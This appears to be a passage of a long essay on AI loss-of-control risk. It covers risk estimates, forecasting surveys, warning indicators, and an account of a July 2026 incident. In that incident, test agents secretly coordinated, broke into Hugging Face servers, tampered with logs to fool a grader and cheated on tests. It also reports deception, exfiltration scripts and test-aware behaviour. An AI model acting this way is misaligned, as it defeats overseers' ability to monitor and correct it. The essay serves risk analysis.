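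| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | Institutions stop needing people's work and consent | Low, because prosperity can hide it | Good early, poor once the army and the law run on AI |
| Drift towards measurable targets | Years to decades | AI improves the figures instead of what they stand for | Low, because the figures look good | Good while people can still understand and correct the targets |
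| Linked automation failures | Slow build-up, then days | A shock spreads through systems that people can't do without | Low during the build-up, then obvious | Depends on whether people can still work without AI |
| Bounded loss, as in the power grid | Minutes to weeks | One system pursues the wrong target | High once the damage starts | Good while staff, equipment and backups remain |
| Control that holds | Decades | Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards | Failures are mostly local and visible | High, because people keep the means to withdraw AI |

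## Estimating how likely these outcomes are

A planner with a limited budget needs to know how likely each trajectory is, how fast it would unfold, and whether people could reverse it. Most published estimates concern the worst outcomes, an AI takeover or human extinction. Forecasters produce them by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, surveying large groups of people, or stating a personal judgement. The estimates range from almost 0% to 99%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

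### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of one kind of AI takeover by 2070. The AI systems he considered outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He split this scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

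| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
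| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%.

Carlsmith was most doubtful about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and thought lawsuits, regulation and public anger would discourage companies from releasing a system they weren't sure about. They might still release one because it was very profitable or because less careful rivals were doing so. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far short of humanity losing power. But he thought a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

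In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He left the six figures unchanged, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

### How little it takes to move the total

Small changes to the probabilities of several premises can double Carlsmith's result. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% increases the total from 5% to 10%. Few people could explain why the probability of a premise about AI in 2070 should be 46% rather than 40%.

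Suppose one forecaster gives each of the six premises a 70% probability, another gives each 80% and a third gives each 90%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives them overall estimates of 12%, 26% and 53%, although all three would call every step likely. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

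The result also changes with time. A reader in late 2026 who considers the first two premises nearly certain will get about 10% by multiplying Carlsmith's figures for the other four. The calculation is most useful when read this way, because people can see which step they disagree about.

### Whether multiplying hides the risk

Each added premise lowers the total probability, just as each added detail makes a story less likely. Carlsmith worried that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument split into more premises will seem less likely. He tried to check this by regrouping his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this was much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also regarded his total as a lower bound, since a disaster could happen without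 all six being true. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even if nobody had a strong incentive to.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the paper may bias people towards low estimates because it lists the steps to disaster rather than the steps to safety. Suppose that people have to get six things right to reach a future in which AI is safe, such as solving alignment and preventing theft, and that each has a 90% chance. The chance of getting all six right is 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of failure. A forecaster who is optimistic about each step can therefore arrive at a low or a high risk, depending on which list they start from. Neither list is wrong in principle, so forecasters would do well to try both.

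A commenter on the post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made a simpler version of this point. A 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen before 2070, which the commenter thought was far too confident.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, thinks single figures can make the risk look higher than it probably is. After allowing for uncertainty about each step, Bates put the risk at about 1.6% and thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3%. Suppose, for example, that a disaster needs three steps, and the real chance of each is independently equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The average chance of disaster is 12.5%, but half the time the real chance is 3.2% or less, and one time in eight it is 51%.

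The average risk can be high even if the world is probably fairly safe. Someone who has to act without knowing which case they are in should still use the average, because about half of the total risk comes from the one dangerous case in eight.

### One question in three wordings

In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked for an overall probability instead of breaking the outcome into steps. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. Some were asked how likely they thought "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was. Each of these respondents saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

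| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so respondents should not rate extinction from loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet their median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, more than two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Adding a limit of 100 years barely changed the answers, although it excludes extinction after that period.

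In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% in the table, even though the researchers were now assuming that very powerful AI would exist. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered their estimates.

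The effect can be much bigger among non-experts. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI with and without seeing example odds of unlikely events. The two sets of answers differed by a factor of nearly a million.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which Grace and colleagues describe as typical for a large expert survey. If people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, the results are too high. For example, if the 85% who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, the true mean for the first question would be under 7%. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because worried people study them more.

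Researchers' estimates of the risk hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT was released in between and their forecast for human-level AI became 13 years earlier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another round in 2024. Since the published answers date from 2023, they are better evidence of how people respond to such questions than of what researchers believe now.

Later studies have asked other groups versions of the first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% among attendees before an event at Harvard. The organisers had changed the wording and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but the main reason for the difference is probably that worried people chose to come. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241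 AI models. The models learned from text written by people, presumably including coverage of these surveys, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### A tournament that changed few minds

Forecasters might do better with months to study the question and an incentive to listen to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and conflicts). The participants worked through four stages and could win money for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

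Nobody could be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In earlier tests on Covid-19 policies, it had worked about as well as scoring forecasts against what actually happened.

In *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Karger reported that the participants' beliefs converged very little despite months of debate, and that they disagreed about AI more than about any other risk.

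In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

Past accuracy hasn't settled who is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 shorter-range questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This weakens the argument for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures on the grounds that superforecasters are more accurate. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since accuracy about 2025 is only weak evidence of accuracy about 2100. In *What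 did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute says it hopes to learn whether the most accurate people hold different views on long-term risk once the tournament's questions about 2030 have answers.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

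| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way suggests that much of the disagreement about risk could be about how fast AI will progress. A forecaster who accepted the two figures for 2100 and thought the two worlds equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%. Participants on both sides agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that deaths would reach 10% of the population, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

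The panel's outcome differs from losing control. It would include terrorists using AI to make a virus that killed a billion people, but not an AI takeover that everyone survived.

The threshold matters at least as much as the speed. The same panel estimated the probability of a far smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters' scepticism about extinction therefore doesn't seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

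*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similarly low bar, counting an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina, at about $160 billion in 2021 prices, would have qualified. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. The low bar makes this result less alarming than it looks next to FRI's 1%.

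### What individuals said in 2026

Christiano said in his Toronto lectures that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he said, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he didn't expect people to take the fastest route, but he thought it would be exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He said he had no model or reference class to support the figure, and that any number would be a subjective opinion.

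It is easy to drop the condition from an estimate like this. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, described the risk as perhaps 50% without significant extra precautions. By the end of the same sentence he wrote of driving it down "from 50%", as though that were the risk today.

Several people at AI companies gave estimates in September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments didn't regulate AI and companies didn't coordinate a slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Amodei warned that month of agents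 taking over the internet if companies didn't give more time to safeguards, but The Korea Times reports no probability for this.

These estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in ten years would be about 1% a year, Williams's 70% in three years about 33%, and the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 about 0.04%. The risk almost certainly isn't constant, but the conversion shows that Hubinger's estimate, though only about three times the experts' in total, is more than 25 times higher per year.

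*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the existential risk from AI at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Its survey of AI experts found that many had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives LeCun's figure as less than 0.01%. It also reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

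Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains that people who broadly agree can seem to be arguing because they are predicting different events. AI might automate AI research in one year, pass the point after which human decisions no longer matter in another, visibly take charge later still, and kill people later or never. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future during 2027, which is compatible with a high probability that AI will be able to do AI research by then.

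The table sets out what the main figures refer to.

| Who | Outcome | By when | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Humanity permanently loses power to AI | 2070 | None | 5%, later over 10% |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
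| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | Median 2% or 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | None | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
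| Christiano | AI takeover | Not stated | People build AI the fastest, easiest way | About 50% |

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, and that all three fail here.

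Past cases are hard to use for these estimates because there is no reference class. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal writes that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would cover only today's systems.

Theory can replace past cases in estimating how likely some disasters are. No asteroid impact has caused human extinction, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. Physicists can work out, partly from nuclear tests, how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent theory for AI, where the main unknowns are what people will invent and how they will govern it.

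They also argue that a forecaster could exaggerate every small risk and still have an excellent record. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and a second who is just as good except that she never gives a figure below 1%. For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, the second forecaster's estimate is ten times too high. But her Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, would on average be only about 0.00008 worse than the perfect forecaster's. If the events they forecast ranged across every probability from 0 to 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she was worse.

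This is a strong argument against trusting an overall score, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable. Among the rarest events, about one in a thousand would happen, while the second forecaster would have predicted ten in a thousand. A few thousand forecasts might be enough to reveal her exaggeration. The harder problem is that a forecaster who was accurate about rare floods and bankruptcies might still be wrong about AI.

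Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should be able to justify limits on people's freedom to those affected, such as developers who would lose access to open AI models, and that a guess is not an adequate justification. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

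They still recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk were negligible. They also accept forecasts of nearer, more measurable events, such as the effects of AI on employment.

### Deciding without a number

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but nobody can check that claim about likelihood either. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule is reasonable for most laws, but it assumes that waiting for proof would do only modest harm, which the two sides dispute.

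Carlsmith makes the related point that people's actions often imply bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. For example, suppose a government values each life at $1 million, so that losing 8 billion people would cost $8 quadrillion, and an $800 billion policy would remove a tenth of whatever extinction risk exists. The policy is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as though the risk were lower or the policy wouldn't work.

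At that price the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would both support the policy, since their estimates of 3% and 0.38% are above 0.1%. If the policy cost $8 trillion, the break-even risk would be 1%, and the two groups would disagree. Officials may therefore need to know only whether the probability is above or below the point at which their decision would change. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes this approach for AI as a whole and examines how high a probability of disaster society should tolerate in return for faster growth.

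By the same calculation, the policy would be worth up to $80 billion even at 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range. Also counting everyone who might live in the future could justify almost any cost. This worries Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

The weakest number in the calculation is probably the tenth by which the policy is assumed to reduce the risk. Nobody has a better basis for estimating that reduction than for estimating the risk itself, and a policy that pushed development to less careful countries might increase the risk. Another reader of the essay pointed out that it isn't clear what to compare the policy with. Climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, but AI companies already work on making their systems controllable, because customers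 won't pay for a product that doesn't follow their instructions.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy. According to a forum summary, two of her reasons are that people can hold forecasters to account for their probabilities and that probabilities complement scenario planning. The first reason works for forecasts that resolve within a few years, but not for extinction by 2100. The second is more convincing, because a scenario can specify the conditions a probability depends on. A planner could ask the same panel of forecasters for the chance of a takeover in a world like the UK's Take-Off and in one like Augmented Growth, and then ask how each policy would change the gap between the two estimates. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) still lists quantitative risk assessment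 for AI as an important open area of research, so for now the answers would be organised opinion.

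## Choosing and reading warning signs

Forecasters' estimates go out of date, so planners need to decide what news would change those estimates, preferably before it arrives. Once an event has happened, someone who expects an AI takeover and someone who thinks it impossible can usually both fit it into what they already believed.

American intelligence analysts developed a method called "indications and warning" during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches and troop deployments. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies this method to AI. In this method, an indicator is a sign to watch for, and an indication is evidence that the sign has appeared.

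### From a scenario to a watch list

A useful warning sign is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in the others. Rising AI test scores are a poor sign because they would appear before a fast takeover, during a slow loss of human influence, and in a future where people keep control and get rich. To find better signs, analysts can start from a scenario's worst moment and ask what someone could have seen a year earlier that they wouldn't have seen in the other scenarios. Before the imagined grid blackout, for instance, an inspector could have seen the reserve fall from 3 GW to 1 GW.

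Each sign also needs a threshold and someone to watch for it. The thresholds here are invented.

| Trajectory | Sign | Threshold | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | Agents on separate tasks work together without permission | 20 agents in one case | The developer, with every alert copied to a regulator |
| Takeover by systems that wait | A model behaves worse when testers disguise the test | Twice as many violations as in the open test | A government testing institute |
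| Gradual disempowerment | An agency can't work without AI | It fails to process one week's payments by hand | The national auditor |
| Bounded loss, as in the power grid | An AI system cuts a safety margin | Reserve below the largest station's output for an hour | The grid regulator |
| Control that holds | Agents exceed their permissions less often | The rate per million tasks falls three years running | An incident-reporting body |

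People who disagree about AI could still agree on whether events had crossed these lines. The last row matters because a list of only bad signs gives people no way to find out that they have been worrying too much.

### Seven indicators and six levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, based on discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts:

- **Scheming:** a system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to do as asked.
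- **Manipulation:** it seeks out and exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or outside help that nobody gave it.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it pursues an aim that worked in training but goes wrong in new situations.
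- **Model and behaviour drift:** it gradually becomes less truthful or less safe after release.

Warning signs such as deception, self-preservation and scheming overlap, which makes them hard to count. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify one 2025 incident as all three. A coding assistant wiped a company's database, then made up more than 4,000 user records and wrongly told its operators that they couldn't restore the data. But chatbots often make confident false statements about things they don't know, so the claim about restoring the data may have been an error.

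Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* it, as when people gradually hand over decisions. But all seven indicators describe how an AI system behaves, so a government that could no longer change its own benefits system after handing those decisions to AI would trigger none of them.

The warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 adds consistent patterns across several incidents. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

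In an interview that the Institute for Security and Technology published with the report, the interviewer described the framework as a way to track "warning shots" and tell policymakers about them before it is too late. Verma said the levels should help policymakers see when to pause, reassess and intervene. This requires enough time to act, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think policymakers will have because they expect loss of control to emerge gradually. Their main evidence is that all seven indicators have already appeared, in laboratories or in products, without a catastrophe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since small incidents would probably come before a fast takeover too.

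### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, which the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

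Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. But they all installed software from one shared store, and discovered they could leave messages for each other in it. Many had a strong reason to ask for help, because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traces the main message board to a request for help posted on 8 July by one agent with an impossible task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the board. By 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

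The agents soon worked out how the test generated its hidden data, so they could have submitted correct answers without attacking anything. But they had read the published paper on the test and expected a grader to check how they got their answers. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it.

The agents turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find records of earlier runs that would show how the scoring worked. One agent found working passwords that people had left exposed on the internet, and others found flaws in the company's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 already active on the board, more than 90% joined in, although their reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

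### Two months of signs

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data were affected. It identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July. An alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure had led investigators to files the agents had stored elsewhere, which included Hugging Face passwords.

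There had been earlier signs.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training can't reach files they need, probe the software store and start leaving each other notes | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes and reaching the internet | OpenAI describes no halt to the work |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
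| 4–5 July | The store crashes, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | They take it offline and close the gaps, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity linked to the store | OpenAI stops the tests |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The responders in early July did act, but they treated the problem as a security fault and fixed the fault. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents had been communicating or understand why it mattered.

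A threshold set beforehand could have helped. For example, OpenAI could have required staff to stop every run of a model if its agents gained administrator rights anywhere, until someone outside the team had explained the behaviour. That rule would have applied on 5 July, six days before the break-in. It would also have delayed valuable research over what looked like a fixable bug, so companies need to agree on such rules before they are in a hurry.

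The incident partly supports the claim that control is lost gradually, because the agents' habit of leaving notes developed over two months. But once they could run code on one Hugging Face server, they took under 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. A monthly review of indicators could have caught the note-leaving, but would have been too infrequent to catch the attack.

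The incident could be placed at three different warning levels. It took place during tests, which points to Level 1. It also involved several indicators at once, attempts at concealment and real harm to another company, which fits much of Level 4. But people stopped the agents and repaired the damage, which points to Level 3, since Verma told the Institute's interviewer that at Level 3 people can still reverse what has happened and at Level 4 they can't. A government that had promised to act at Level 4 wouldn't know whether this incident required it to act.

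### How close it came to a takeover attempt

Christiano's comparison of the incident with a takeover attempt suggests two more indicators: agents seeing people as obstacles, and agents wanting to take over completely. He thinks both were missing in July.

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful tests of such tampering. Whenever the agents explained their reasons, they said they wanted to trick the automated grader, and OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Still, records falsified to trick a grader could also mislead a person.

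The second is harder to judge. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The agents' motive also matters. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring, because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. This motive is more worrying, because it gives an agent a reason to interfere with whoever grades it.

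Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that helped the group, which is odd for a system that cares only about its own score. However, other agents had recruited them partly by pointing out that they had already seen forbidden information and so had little to lose.

Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that an agent trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. The two views are compatible, because even if the commenter is right about the cause, the same cause could produce something worse in a more capable system.

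### What the research says about capability, tendency and opportunity

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control. Three of the team rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and they stress that it isn't a probability.

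The table sorts their properties by the Safety Report's three factors. The fit is rough, since strategic deception takes ability as well as inclination.

| Factor | What the review found | What the July incident adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agency and persuasion weakly plausible, self-replication speculative, situational awareness weakly implausible | Agents can cooperate to break into a well-defended company |
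| Tendency | Deception, reward hacking, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation all weakly plausible | Agents cheated and tried to hide it from a grader |
| Opportunity | Not assessed | Safeguards were off, the agents shared a software store, and some ran for days |

Uuk and colleagues are more cautious in their review than Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who treat the same kind of laboratory result as a sign that the danger has started to appear. No study in the review scored highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues also point out that studies with striking results attract more attention, so their sample probably leaned towards alarming findings, yet they still reached only a weak verdict.

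On the other hand, the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it isn't evidence against a warning based on the July 2026 incident. The incident also supplies some of the real-world evidence that the studies lacked. It is only one case, though, and opportunity may explain much of it. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software from its public products, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. That result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Even if it holds, companies will keep testing their newest models with the safeguards off.

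### How much one sign should change an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign favours one scenario over another. It is the chance of seeing the sign in the first scenario divided by the chance of seeing it in the second. To update an estimate, a planner multiplies the odds by this ratio.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 5% chance that the world is heading for a takeover, which is odds of 1 to 19. The planner's warning sign is agents on separate tasks starting to work together without permission. The planner thinks this has an 80% chance of happening within a year if a takeover is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, because persistent agents might do it in either case. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 40 = 2, so seeing the sign raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%.

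A second sign, that agents deliberately hide their actions from human staff, is rarer but is stronger evidence. Suppose it has a 30% chance of appearing if a takeover is coming and a 3% chance otherwise, for a ratio of 10. If both signs appear, the odds rise to 20 to 19, or about 51%. If agents cooperate but nobody sees them hiding anything from staff, as in July, the planner multiplies the odds by 70 / 97 instead of 10, and the estimate falls to about 7%.

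The July evidence should therefore have worried this planner, but only moderately. Someone using different numbers would reach a different answer, but could say which numbers they disputed. The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent within each scenario, which is doubtful because agents that already cooperate may find it easier to hide things.

The absence of a warning sign is reassuring only if people would have noticed the sign had it been there. If agents are good at hiding things, the chance of catching them might be 5% when a takeover is coming, while false alarms and harmless cases might produce the same sign 3% of the time when no takeover is coming. Seeing nothing would then barely lower the estimate, leaving it at about 9%.

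### Models that notice tests

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour and sometimes taught the models to recognise tests and hide it better. The experiment shows that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it arises by itself.

Uuk and colleagues found weaker evidence for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, than for any other property. The best study they reviewed was evidence against it, and it was hard to tell whether models in the other studies understood their situation or were repeating memorised text. Strict scoring changed the verdict to "highly implausible", while generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Later models may differ from those in the studies.

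A small increase in how often a dangerous model recognises tests could make it much harder to catch. Suppose the model breaks the rules in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real use, and never in those it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, 100 tests have an 87% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 99%, the chance is only 18%.

Testers can disguise their tests or read the model's written reasoning. The reasoning was useful after the July incident because the agents discussed their cheating openly and seemed to assume that the grader wouldn't read it. OpenAI plans to monitor reasoning more closely, which will work as long as models keep writing down what they intend to do.

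Some tests would also be too dangerous to run realistically. Nobody could responsibly let a model try to copy itself across the open internet, for example, so Uuk and colleagues think the evidence on the most dangerous abilities may always be weak.

### Signs that fit several scenarios

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, according to the Hindustan Times. This looks like the beginning of a plot, but OpenAI suspects, though it isn't certain, that it was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions in text. A planner would need to know more about the training before treating the incident as evidence for either explanation.

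Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests. One model attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. This attack fits a future in which tests are badly configured at least as well as one in which AI is hostile. Another model broke into unrelated accounts but then backed off, which is easier to read as a good sign.

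The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of models trying to deceive or manipulate people to get results, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. This suggests a tendency in that model more than in AI generally, although the figures would be more informative with a count of how many opportunities each model had.

The same problem affects the totals. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If people were using 20% more agents by then, the rate per agent had fallen. The July news probably also led people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

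### Who raises the alarm

Companies see most of the signs first, and they have an interest in how others read them, because alarm can help sell their shares and reassurance can protect their sales. OpenAI emphasised that the July agents ran without the safeguards in its products, which is true but also helps the company. Its admission that staff had noticed the agents in June and let the test continue deserves more weight, because a company has little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

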